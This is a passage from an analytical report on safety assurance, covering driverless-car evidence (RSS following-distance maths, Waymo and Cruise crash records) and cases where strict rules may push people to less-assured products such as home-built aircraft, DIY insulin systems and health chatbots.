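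A more serious difficulty is that early release could put some people at greater risk even while total deaths fell. The average driver's fatality rate includes crashes involving drunk drivers, and Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol impairment is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If taking drunk drivers off the road prevented all of those deaths and barely reduced the miles driven, the remaining drivers would be 41% safer than average. A car only 10% safer than average would then be about 50% more dangerous than they are. This is an upper estimate, since some of those crashes would have happened anyway. But a careful, sober driver could reasonably refuse to switch to such a car, and pedestrians would have no choice about being exposed to it. Britain's "careful and competent" standard deals with much of this problem, but it means a longer wait.

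Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes the group's founder, Harvey Rosenfield, who called the promised safety benefits speculation and warned that the cars would bring new risks while they shared the road with human drivers. His criticism was fair in 2017, when nobody had much evidence from cars without a driver. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles, although it said neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

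Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, although RAND's early-release scenario assumed that people would be able to. Regulation is unlikely to be the main reason, because the United States had no federal approval process for such cars and some states required very little. The technology took longer to develop than the scenario assumed. Meanwhile, many drivers bought assistance systems that a human has to supervise.

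### A provable rule for following another car

Engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driving systems, wanted a safety guarantee that didn't depend on counting deaths. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that society will accept no more than one death per billion hours of machine driving, a limit partly inspired by aviation. They estimate that testing a car against this limit on the road would take 30 billion miles, and that the testing might have to start again whenever someone changed a line of the planning software. The limit is meant to be 1,000 times safer than human driving, but RAND's figures put the human death rate at about a third of what they assume, which would make it only about 300 times safer.

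Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a set of rules, and they can prove that a car that follows the rules never causes a crash. The car can still be hit, for example when it is hemmed in on a motorway and a neighbouring car swerves into it. Only staying off the road would rule that out. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

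For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ (rho) seconds to respond, and might be accelerating at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B.

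The first two terms are how far the rear car travels before it starts to brake, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the braking distance of the car in front, which adds to the room available. Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s (67 miles per hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the possible acceleration is 2 m/s². If the rear car can count on braking at 4 m/s² and the front car might brake at 8 m/s², then

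d = 15 + 0.25 + 31²/8 − 30²/16 = 15.25 + 120.125 − 56.25 ≈ 79 m

The proof that this gap prevents a collision is short. As long as the gap is larger than d, the car may drive normally. When the gap shrinks to d, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. It can't hit the other car while doing this, because d is long enough for both cars to stop in the worst case the assumptions allow. If it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Either way, it resumes normal driving with a safe gap, so the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked version of this proof and a method for turning the model into program code without losing the guarantee.

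The price of the guarantee is road space. Suppose drivers normally leave a gap of 45 m, or 1.5 seconds, at this speed. With cars 5 m long, each one takes up 50 m of lane, so 2,160 cars can pass in an hour. A gap of 79 m reduces that to 1,284, a loss of about 41%. The loss depends almost entirely on what the designer assumes about braking:

| Braking the rear car can count on | Hardest braking by the car in front | Safe gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
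|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m | 1,284 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m | 2,450 |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 19 m | 4,488 |
| 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 23 m | 3,874 |
| 4 m/s² | No limit | 135 m | 769 |

The second row shows how a guarantee can encourage better engineering. If a manufacturer could rely on its cars braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, they would need less space than the human drivers in this example, and the guarantee would no longer reduce road capacity. The guarantee in the last row assumes that the car in front might do anything, even stop instantly as if it had hit a wall. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally.

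These capacities apply only if every car in the lane follows the rule. A few RSS cars among many human drivers would have little effect on capacity, but they would have trouble keeping a 79 m gap on a busy motorway, because other drivers would move into it and the RSS cars would have to slow down to open a new one.

If an assumption is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, but the consequences aren't necessarily severe. Suppose the car in front has excellent tyres and slows at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. A rear car that started 79 m behind and did only the minimum the rule requires would hit it at about 9.5 m/s (21 miles per hour). Braking at 4.5 m/s² instead of 4 would have avoided the collision. A real car would presumably brake as hard as it could, so it has some protection not included in the proof.

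Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others. This would make the trade-off between safety and capacity a public decision. It would also give the company some protection, because another party would officially be at fault for a crash outside the agreed assumptions.

The proof covers only the car's decisions, and a car that doesn't detect the vehicle in front won't brake for it. Mobileye therefore uses separate sensing systems to detect each object, which it says reduces the driving data needed from a billion hours to about 100,000. If two systems fail independently, each in one hour out of 32,000, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that each system is this reliable takes about 95,000 hours of testing. But the same assumption of independence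 failed for Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, and heavy rain might blind two sensors at once.

### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence about real driverless cars comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and now runs driverless taxis. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

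The company compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, and counts every crash regardless of fault. The crash counts below follow from its published percentages and differences. The last column gives rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated from those counts as if the human rate were known exactly.

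| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the wrong human benchmark could still exaggerate them. In the last row, Waymo increased the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

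The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and counted only the crashes it judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60–75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

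Both comparisons found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but their benchmarks differ widely. In San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an adjustment for unreported crashes, but would still be about 4.6 without it. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets its taxis use, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the wider urban area. Waymo's method seems fairer for judging a city taxi. But even against Teoh and colleagues' figure, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be about 47% lower.

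Waymo's cars are best at avoiding the crashes that they could cause. A driverless car can keep a safe distance from the car in front, but can't do much about the driver behind. Teoh and colleagues found that the cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often, and that reduction could be due to chance. Waymo's own figures have a similar pattern, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions and 48% fewer in which one vehicle hit another from behind.

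Empty cars account for some of the reduction in injuries, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. They can't explain most of it, because Waymo also counts injuries outside its cars, and its reduction in crashes that set off an airbag was about as large.

Waymo has driven 271 million miles, almost the 275 million in RAND's test, but that test allows no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report deaths separately. At the human rate in the IIHS data, vehicles driven 271 million miles would be involved in about six fatal crashes. Waymo could show an improvement with 95% confidence if its cars had been in no more than one, but two would be slightly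 too many.

The record covers a limited kind of driving. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The record also combines many software versions, so a new version could be worse than the average for some time before anyone could tell from crash data. David Harkey, who heads IIHS, seems about right in describing the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

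These figures also give an idea of how much harm a delay would do now. By Waymo's benchmark, its cars prevent about 310 injury crashes, 20 of them serious or fatal, for every 100 million miles they drive in place of people. By the IIHS rates, they prevent about 120. On either estimate, a regulator would need a strong reason to keep a fleet of this quality off the road for a year.

### Why Waymo grew and Cruise closed

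Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under the same state rules as Waymo. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

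A proof like Mobileye's might not have helped, because another driver caused the first collision and the worst failure came afterwards, when the car applied a normally sensible rule to a situation it had misclassified. Engineers made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX.

Cruise's crash reports would not have given much warning either. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in 9 of its 41 driverless crashes that people would probably have reported to the police. For Waymo it was 10 of 64. The difference could be due to chance, and Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to compare crash rates.

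The backlash was narrower than RAND had feared. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that a crash by an immature car could stop the whole industry. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Teoh and colleagues say that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. Yet Waymo drove about 40 million driverless miles in 2024, the year after Cruise's suspension, far more than in any earlier year. Companies with a good record can apparently survive a competitor's disaster, so early release is a bigger risk for the company that tries it than for society.

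Waymo expanded in stages. Google's cars covered about 1.3 million test miles from 2009 to 2015, nearly always with a trained operator at the wheel. The driverless taxi service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a driver that year. San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Each stage exposed a small number of people to an unproven car and supplied evidence for the next, much as the first months of service do for a new airliner. With that evidence, Waymo expanded quickly, and its driverless mileage in San Francisco grew almost 200-fold between 2022 and 2024.

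Before Waymo releases a new version of its system without a human driver, it also prepares a safety case, which has to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". Afterwards, the company uses crash data to check whether its process works. The evidence doesn't show that this work caused Waymo's low crash rate. Waymo has also had more time than its competitors, a very rich parent company, and expensive sensors, all of which could also have lowered it. California's permits can't explain why Waymo did better than Cruise, because both companies had them.

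The safety case probably helped, since a company that has to write down why its car is safe will notice some of the gaps. But the crash rate could be just as low if Waymo's engineers had built an excellent car and then written the safety case to describe it. Waymo could help settle whether the safety case made its cars safer by publishing which releases its safety process held back and what was wrong with them.

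## When people turn to products with less assurance

A pilot who can't afford a certified instrument may carry an uncertified one, and a person with diabetes who is tired of waiting for an approved device may build their own. Critics of strict safety rules often cite such cases, but it takes some work to show that the rules caused the switch, and more to show that the switch did harm.

A rule causes displacement if it makes the assured product late, expensive or restricted, and people move to a less assured product for that reason. The displacement is harmful if total harm goes up, counting the accidents the substitute causes as well as the ones the rule prevents. People may also choose the substitute because it is cheap to make, more fun or better, in which case the rule didn't cause the switch. The substitute should be compared with whatever people would otherwise have used. A home-built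 device could be more dangerous than an approved one but much safer than the old equipment it replaced.

### Instruments in small aircraft

Owners of certified aeroplanes couldn't legally install the cheap angle-of-attack indicator, so the tenfold price gap mostly led them to go without one. Handheld satellite navigation is a better example of people switching to a less assured product, because pilots could bring it on board without anyone's approval.

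Greg Bowles credited these devices with reducing the number of pilots who fly working aircraft into the ground. According to Baldwin, such crashes were about the second most common cause of fatal accidents in private flying until around 2007, and by 2012 they had dropped out of the top ten.

Independent evidence is less favourable. In *Accident Analysis*, Kenny reports that the safety institute of AOPA, the private pilots' association, compared accidents in 1995–2004 with those in 2005–2014, when portable devices became common. In cloud or poor visibility, all accidents fell by 42% but crashes into terrain fell by only 20%, so their share of these accidents rose from 10% to 14%. On clear nights, crashes into terrain fell by 16%, compared with 35% for all accidents. Kenny suspects that some pilots used the devices to fly in conditions they would once have avoided.

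The FAA's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* nevertheless credits technology with a dramatic fall in these crashes over 20 years. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because the number of crashes did fall. But Kenny attributes much of the general decline in accidents to pilots flying less, and these crashes could make up a rising share of accidents just because other kinds fell faster. Settling the question would require comparing crashes per hour flown between pilots who carried the devices and similar pilots who didn't. Without that comparison, Bowles's claim that uncertified devices saved lives and the opposite claim are both plausible but unproven.

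The uncertified devices could distract pilots. Max Trescott, a flight instructor whom Baldwin interviewed, knew pilots who had failed their instrument-flying tests because they were fiddling with equipment on their laps. A properly installed display would avoid that problem but may bring others. General Aviation News cites a study by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents. The study found that aircraft with modern electronic displays had about twice the fatal accident rate of similar aircraft with conventional instruments. Owners may well fly the better-equipped aircraft on longer trips and in worse weather, so the displays may not be at fault. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that every expensive instrument would have saved lives if it had been cheaper.

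The FAA has since removed much of the obstacle. After simplifying approval for angle-of-attack indicators, it extended the approach in July 2016 to other optional safety equipment, including terrain warnings and some autopilots, according to its *Regulatory Roadblock Reduction*. It also rewrote Part 23, its design rules for small aeroplanes. The old rules were based on designs from the 1950s and 1960s, and the FAA admitted in *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) that the extra procedures for anything new were costly and discouraged innovation. The new rules, in force since August 2017, mostly state the required safety result and let manufacturers use agreed industry standards to show that they have achieved it.

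The FAA (2016) estimated that the new Part 23 would cost $3.9 million and produce only $27.8 million in benefits. Cheaper certification accounted for $9.9 million of the benefits, or about half a million dollars a year for the entire industry over roughly 20 years. The other $17.9 million came from safety, and was roughly what the US government would then have paid to prevent two deaths. The FAA attributed the safety benefits to new requirements on stalls and icing, so most of the estimated benefit came from making the rules stricter. The estimate probably omits the value of products that nobody would have developed under the old rules.

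New design rules will also take a long time to change the fleet. *Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* (2025) puts the age of a typical small American aeroplane at 45 to 48 years. The FAA's *2025 General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives a fatal accident rate of 0.83 per 100,000 hours in the 2017 financial year and an estimated 0.68 in 2024, with a rise to 0.95 in between. The reforms, especially the simpler approval of equipment for old aircraft, may have contributed to the fall, but the figures can't show how much.

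### Home-built aircraft

Some people avoid certification by building their own aeroplane, usually from a kit. American law allows this if amateurs do most of the work for education or recreation. No regulation sets design requirements for the materials, structure or instruments. According to the NTSB's *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), there were nearly 33,000 such aircraft, and their numbers and flying hours had grown over a decade in which private flying declined overall.

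From 2001 to 2010, home-built aircraft had about four times as many fatal accidents per flight hour as comparable aircraft. So if certification costs pushed people into building their own, the shift was probably harmful. But nobody has measured how many builders would have bought a certified aeroplane if certification had cost less. Many enjoy building, and some want performance that no factory offers.

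The fourfold difference also exaggerates what certification would achieve. The NTSB found that engine failure and loss of control were by far the most common kinds of accident, while structural failure was uncommon. Pilots of the home-built aircraft that crashed had plenty of flying experience but much less in the type they were flying, and certifying the design would not have made them more familiar with it. In 2011, 14 of the 224 accidents happened on a new owner's first flight in a second-hand aircraft.

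By a rough calculation, equipment failure accounts for about 19% of the gap. *Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* says that equipment failure starts about 8% of accidents in private flying, and finds that its share of fatal accidents is twice as high for home-built aircraft as for certified ones. If certified aircraft had 100 fatal accidents over a given number of hours, eight of them from equipment failure, home-built aircraft would have 400 over the same hours, 64 of them from equipment failure. Equipment failure would then account for 56 of the 300 extra accidents. Certification could explain more of the gap than that, because the rules also cover how an aeroplane behaves near a stall, and an accident caused by an aeroplane's poor handling would count as loss of control, not equipment failure.

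Since 2004, the FAA has tried to draw buyers away from home-built aircraft by letting manufacturers sell "light-sport" aircraft without full certification if they declare that the aircraft meet industry standards. These aircraft had to weigh less than 1,320 pounds, or slightly more if they operated on water. By January 2023, manufacturers had produced 5,321 of them. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023) reports that their fatal accident rate since 2011 lies between the rates for home-built and certified aeroplanes of a similar kind, as the agency had hoped.

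This happened even though the manufacturers' declarations were not very reliable at first. The FAA assessed 14 manufacturers and found in 2010 that most of the facilities could not fully show that their aircraft met the standards. It responded with regular audits.

In July 2025 the FAA issued a final rule, known as MOSAIC, that expands the light-sport category. It removes the weight limit, which had kept out some safety equipment, and allows aeroplanes with four seats, retractable landing gear and higher speeds. One aim listed in the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)* is to make these aircraft a more attractive alternative to ones with less assurance. According to AVweb's *MOSAIC Is Here*, the new light-sport aircraft will probably compete directly with high-performance home-built aircraft.

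They will also compete with certified aeroplanes, so the rule could cause displacement as well as reverse it. Suppose the fatal accident rate is 1 for certified aeroplanes, 2 for light-sport ones and 4 for home-built ones. Moving an hour of flying from a home-built aircraft to a light-sport one would then prevent twice as much harm as moving an hour from a certified aircraft would add. MOSAIC would reduce deaths unless certified aeroplanes lost more than twice as many hours to it as home-built ones did. If the light-sport rate were 3, it would increase deaths once certified aeroplanes lost more than half as many hours as home-built ones. The FAA's proposal gives only the order of the three rates, so it is hard to tell which example is closer to the truth.

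Fatal accidents in home-built aircraft were also already falling before MOSAIC. AVweb reports that they fell from 39 to 28 in the year to September 2023 and had nearly halved over 15 years. If the rate per flight hour has fallen too, there is less to gain from persuading people to buy a different kind of aircraft. The part of MOSAIC that lets manufacturers certify the new aircraft took effect only in July 2026, so it is too early to see its effect on accidents.

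### Infants on airliners

US airlines let a child under two travel on an adult's lap without a ticket, which is less safe than using a child seat. When a United Airlines DC-10 crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, four children were travelling on laps and one of them died. The FAA considered requiring child seats but abandoned the idea in 2005 because some parents would drive rather than buy another ticket, and driving is much more dangerous per mile than flying.

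In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes*, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) calculated how many families would have to switch from flying to driving for the rule to do more harm than good. They estimated that child seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in American air crashes. The number is small because airliners rarely crash, and a child seat makes no difference in many of the crashes that do happen.

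They also found that each extra dollar a family had to pay per round trip would add $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death. Multiplying that by 0.4 implies about 2.56 million round trips a year. If d is the number of extra deaths for each round trip that moves from air to road, the rule breaks even when the share of families switching is

0.4 ÷ (2,560,000 × d)

With d at two deaths per million round trips, the break-even share is 7.8%:

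| Families who drive instead | Extra road deaths a year | Net effect of the rule on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.30 fewer |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.14 fewer |
| 8% | 0.41 | about zero |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.11 more |
| 20% | 1.02 | 0.62 more |

Two deaths per million trips is a cautious assumption. For a 1,000-mile round trip, it is about a seventh of the average American road death rate per mile at the time, which is low enough to allow for careful parents and good roads. Newman and colleagues put the break-even share at 5–10%, depending on the distance, the driver and how well the seats work, and thought it unlikely to be above 15%.

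Two parents with a baby would have to buy three tickets instead of two, which would cost 50% more if there were no discount. If every 10% increase in price led 2% of families to drive, 10% would switch, which is more than enough to make the rule harmful in the example. But some families would stay at home, which puts nobody in danger, and others would be flying too far to drive.

The NTSB has long urged the FAA to require child seats, and doubts that so many families would drive instead. Some evidence suggests that travellers do respond to smaller burdens. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) estimates that the baggage screening introduced in 2002 reduced passenger numbers by about 6%, and that the extra driving probably killed more than 100 people. Parents of infants might react differently to an extra fare than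 business travellers do to a queue.

The FAA's decision looks reasonable, though it rests on a forecast of how families would behave. The argument also assumes that families would pay for the seat. If airlines had to provide it free, few families would have a reason to drive, and the rule would probably save a small number of lives. Airlines, or other passengers through higher fares, would then bear the cost, which would still be very high for each death prevented.

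### Home-built insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin because their bodies make almost none. Too little lets blood sugar rise and damages the body over years, while too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. An automated system takes a reading from a glucose sensor every five minutes, predicts how the level will change, and adjusts an insulin pump.

Companies already sold sensors and pumps in 2013, but none sold a system that connected them in this way. Some patients and parents started writing the software themselves, under the slogan "We are not waiting". They published a design called OpenAPS in 2015. The FDA approved the first commercial system that adjusted insulin automatically, Medtronic's 670G, in September 2016, and Medtronic began selling it the following year.

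The home-built systems therefore pass the first parts of the displacement test better than any other case here. The assured product was late, and users said this was why they built their own. Engineering and clinical trials took most of the time, and Medtronic would have needed to do much of that work under any sensible rules. The FDA's review of the 670G took only about three months, so it was not the main cause of the delay.

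The best evidence on safety comes from the CREATE trial in New Zealand, which Burnside and colleagues (2022) reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. They randomly assigned 97 children and adults to use an insulin pump and glucose sensor, either with open-source software that adjusted the insulin automatically or with no automatic adjustment. They then compared how much of the time each group's glucose was in the target range during the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

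| | Time in range before | Time in range at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source automation (44 people) | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor only (53 people) | 57.7% | 54.5% |

Allowing for the difference at the start, automation added 14 percentage points, or about three hours and 20 minutes a day. Commercial systems do about as well. Tandem's Control-IQ, which the FDA authorised in December 2019, added 11 points in a six-month trial. The two trials had different participants, so the three-point difference doesn't show that the home-built software was better.

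Nobody in either group of the CREATE trial had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. But the 44 people using the open-source system were followed for only 24 weeks, or about 20 person-years in total. By the rule of three, their true rate of severe low blood sugar could still have been as high as about 15 per 100 person-years. The trial also gave people a new pump and professional support, whereas many people who built their own systems at home used old Medtronic pumps. They used these pumps because a security flaw let outside software send commands, and the same flaw could in principle have let a stranger send commands too.

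Lum and colleagues (2021) followed 558 people who had chosen to start using Loop, another home-built system, in everyday life. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73%. They reported 18.7 episodes of severe low blood sugar per 100 person-years, down from 181 in the three months before they started. Loop probably didn't cause all of that fall, because people often try something new after a bad period and would have improved anyway. Even so, the results show no sign that the software made them less safe.

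In May 2019 the FDA warned patients against unauthorised systems after a person using one had an accidental insulin overdose and needed medical help. One report can't establish how often this happens, and people using approved pumps have overdoses too. The warning would have been more useful if it had compared the risk with that of managing insulin by hand, which many of these people would have gone back to.

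So turning to a less assured product probably reduced harm in this case. But the users were unusually motivated and mostly risked their own or their children's health, so the same may not hold for every unapproved medical device.

The home-built systems also helped produce an assured one. Tidepool, a non-profit, turned Loop into a product, used data from Loop's existing users to support its application, and received FDA clearance in January 2023. Patients couldn't buy it as a complete system until 2025, when Sequel began selling a compatible pump. By then, people had been running the home-built version for about nine years.

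### Health software and chatbots

The FDA reviews software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A general-purpose chatbot can discuss symptoms of the same diseases without review if the company doesn't market it for diagnosis or treatment. Because review depends largely on what the maker claims, a small company that builds a careful tool for depression may face much more regulation than a large one whose chatbot talks to millions of depressed people.

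Woebot, a therapy chatbot that mostly gave replies people had written in advance, seems to be an example. Its company sought FDA authorisation for a version that would treat patients, and shut the app down in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, but also said that AI was moving faster than the regulator. By then many people were using ChatGPT for emotional support.

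These people would have used ChatGPT even if Woebot had won approval quickly. ChatGPT was free and could talk about anything, and most of its users had probably never heard of Woebot. Their choice therefore doesn't show that the FDA drove them there. The stronger criticism is that the rules discourage companies from developing an assured alternative, which matters most for people who would prefer one.

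In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach in two guidance documents. One covers software that helps doctors make decisions, which by law can be exempt from review if the doctor can check the basis for its advice. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave only one recommendation generally didn't qualify for this exemption. Under the new version, it can qualify where only one option is medically appropriate. The other document covers "general wellness" products, and gives makers of wearable devices more freedom to report measurements such as blood pressure if they make no medical claims. In July 2025 the FDA had sent the company Whoop a warning letter about a feature that reported this kind of measurement.

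These changes reduce displacement in a rather formal sense, by exempting more products from review. That helps if the reviews added little safety, as Rogers's study suggests was true of some low-risk devices. But a person who sees a reassuring blood pressure reading on a watch may skip a proper test, whatever the maker says the reading is for. The new guidance also does little for companies like Woebot, because software that treats patients directly still needs review.

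Evidence on whether health chatbots do more good than harm is thin. Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial, first published in 2025, in which 1,298 British adults decided what to do about invented medical problems. Some could consult one of three language models, while the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full description. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and were no better than the comparison group at choosing where to seek care.

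The problem arose largely because people left out important details or misunderstood the chatbots' answers. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions because they are far more capable. The trial's design is still the right one, because it compares chatbots with what people would otherwise use. However, the trial did not cover long emotional conversations, where the worst reported harms have occurred. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. A lawsuit can't show how common such harm is, or how many people the same chatbot has helped.

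### Cars that a driver must supervise

Many new cars can steer, brake and keep their lane, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise all work this way. Because the human is legally the driver, a company can sell such a system in California without the permits that a driverless service needs. Tesla told California's regulators that its system required a human driver, so it did not have to file the annual reports required of companies that test autonomous cars.

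The crash reports that NHTSA, the federal regulator, has required since 2021 also cover these systems. In about the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes, 273 of them involving Teslas. These numbers are almost useless for comparing companies. Tesla had far more cars with these systems on the road, and its cars send crash data automatically, while other manufacturers may hear about a crash only if somebody complains. The reports also don't give miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them.

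NHTSA examined 956 reported Tesla crashes before closing its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to have played a part. In 59 crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, but updated cars were still crashing, so NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

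In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving in about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA has also investigated Ford's BlueCruise after two fatal nighttime crashes into stationary vehicles in 2024.

Human drivers also hit stationary vehicles and run red lights, so none of this shows that supervised systems are more dangerous than ordinary driving. But there is little evidence that they are safer. IIHS, the insurers' research institute, reported in 2024 that it had found no convincing evidence that partial automation reduces crashes, whereas automatic emergency braking does. It also rated 11 of 14 systems poor at keeping drivers attentive. Waymo's driverless cars, by contrast, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so it would be a serious loss if strict rules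 had pushed people from driverless cars into supervised ones.

Most people bought driver assistance because it was available at a price they could pay, not because safety requirements kept driverless cars off the market. Tesla released Autopilot in 2015, five years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. Even in Arizona, which required very little of driverless companies, people couldn't buy a driverless car. The technology wasn't ready, and the sensors and detailed maps that Waymo uses would have been expensive in a private car.

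The rules may have had more influence on cars that are almost driverless. Mercedes-Benz won approval for Drive Pilot, which lets the driver look away from the road in slow motorway traffic. International rules at first limited such systems to 60 km/h (37 mph). Mercedes charged American customers $2,500 a year for it. In early 2026 it left the feature out of its updated S-Class, citing weak demand and high costs, and promoted a system that works on many more roads but that the driver must supervise. This looks like displacement, because Mercedes moved from an expensive, restricted product to one with less assurance. But some of the restrictions were probably necessary. A car that lets its driver read has to handle every emergency until the driver can take over, which is much harder at high speed.

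Uber is a clearer case of a company moving to avoid a rule. In December 2016 it began testing autonomous cars in San Francisco without the state permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person was supervising. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona. One of its cars was involved in a fatal crash there in 2018 while the safety driver was looking at a phone. California's permit requirement might not have prevented the crash, but it was hardly prohibitive, since the permit cost $150 and many competitors already had one.

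If light rules for driver assistance are part of the problem, regulators can tighten those rules without making it harder to approve driverless cars. In September 2025, after a crash in March killed three people in a Xiaomi car, China proposed mandatory safety tests for supervised systems, which it planned to apply from 2027. European countries already require approval under an international regulation that covers how the system monitors the driver. California found in December 2025 that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" had misled customers, and Tesla stopped using it in its marketing there.

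Federal regulators have loosened the crash-reporting rules for driver assistance. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing, though they must still report deaths, airbag deployments and other serious cases. Lawsuits may make up for some of the lost regulatory pressure on companies. In August 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, even though the driver had admitted to reaching for a dropped phone.

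## Mathematical proof: what it covers and what it costs

Slow or expensive assurance can push people towards products with less of it, and until recently mathematical proof was one of the slowest and most expensive kinds. It is also the only kind that can cover every input to a program without testing each one.

Formal verification proves that a model of a program meets a specification. The model also covers the machine the program runs on and whatever else affects it. Software called a proof checker verifies each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

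The checker can't verify that the specification or the model is right. Suppose a pump must never give a patient more than 10 mg of a painkiller in an hour. An engineer specifies "no more than 10 mg between one hour mark on the clock and the next", and proves that the program meets this specification. The proof is valid, but the pump can still give 10 mg at 1:59 and another 10 mg at 2:00. So the engineer changes the specification to cover any period of 60 minutes, then rewrites the program and proves it correct again. The new proof is also valid, but it relies on a model in which the pump always keeps its record of past doses. If changing the battery erases that record, the patient can get a second full dose straight after the first.

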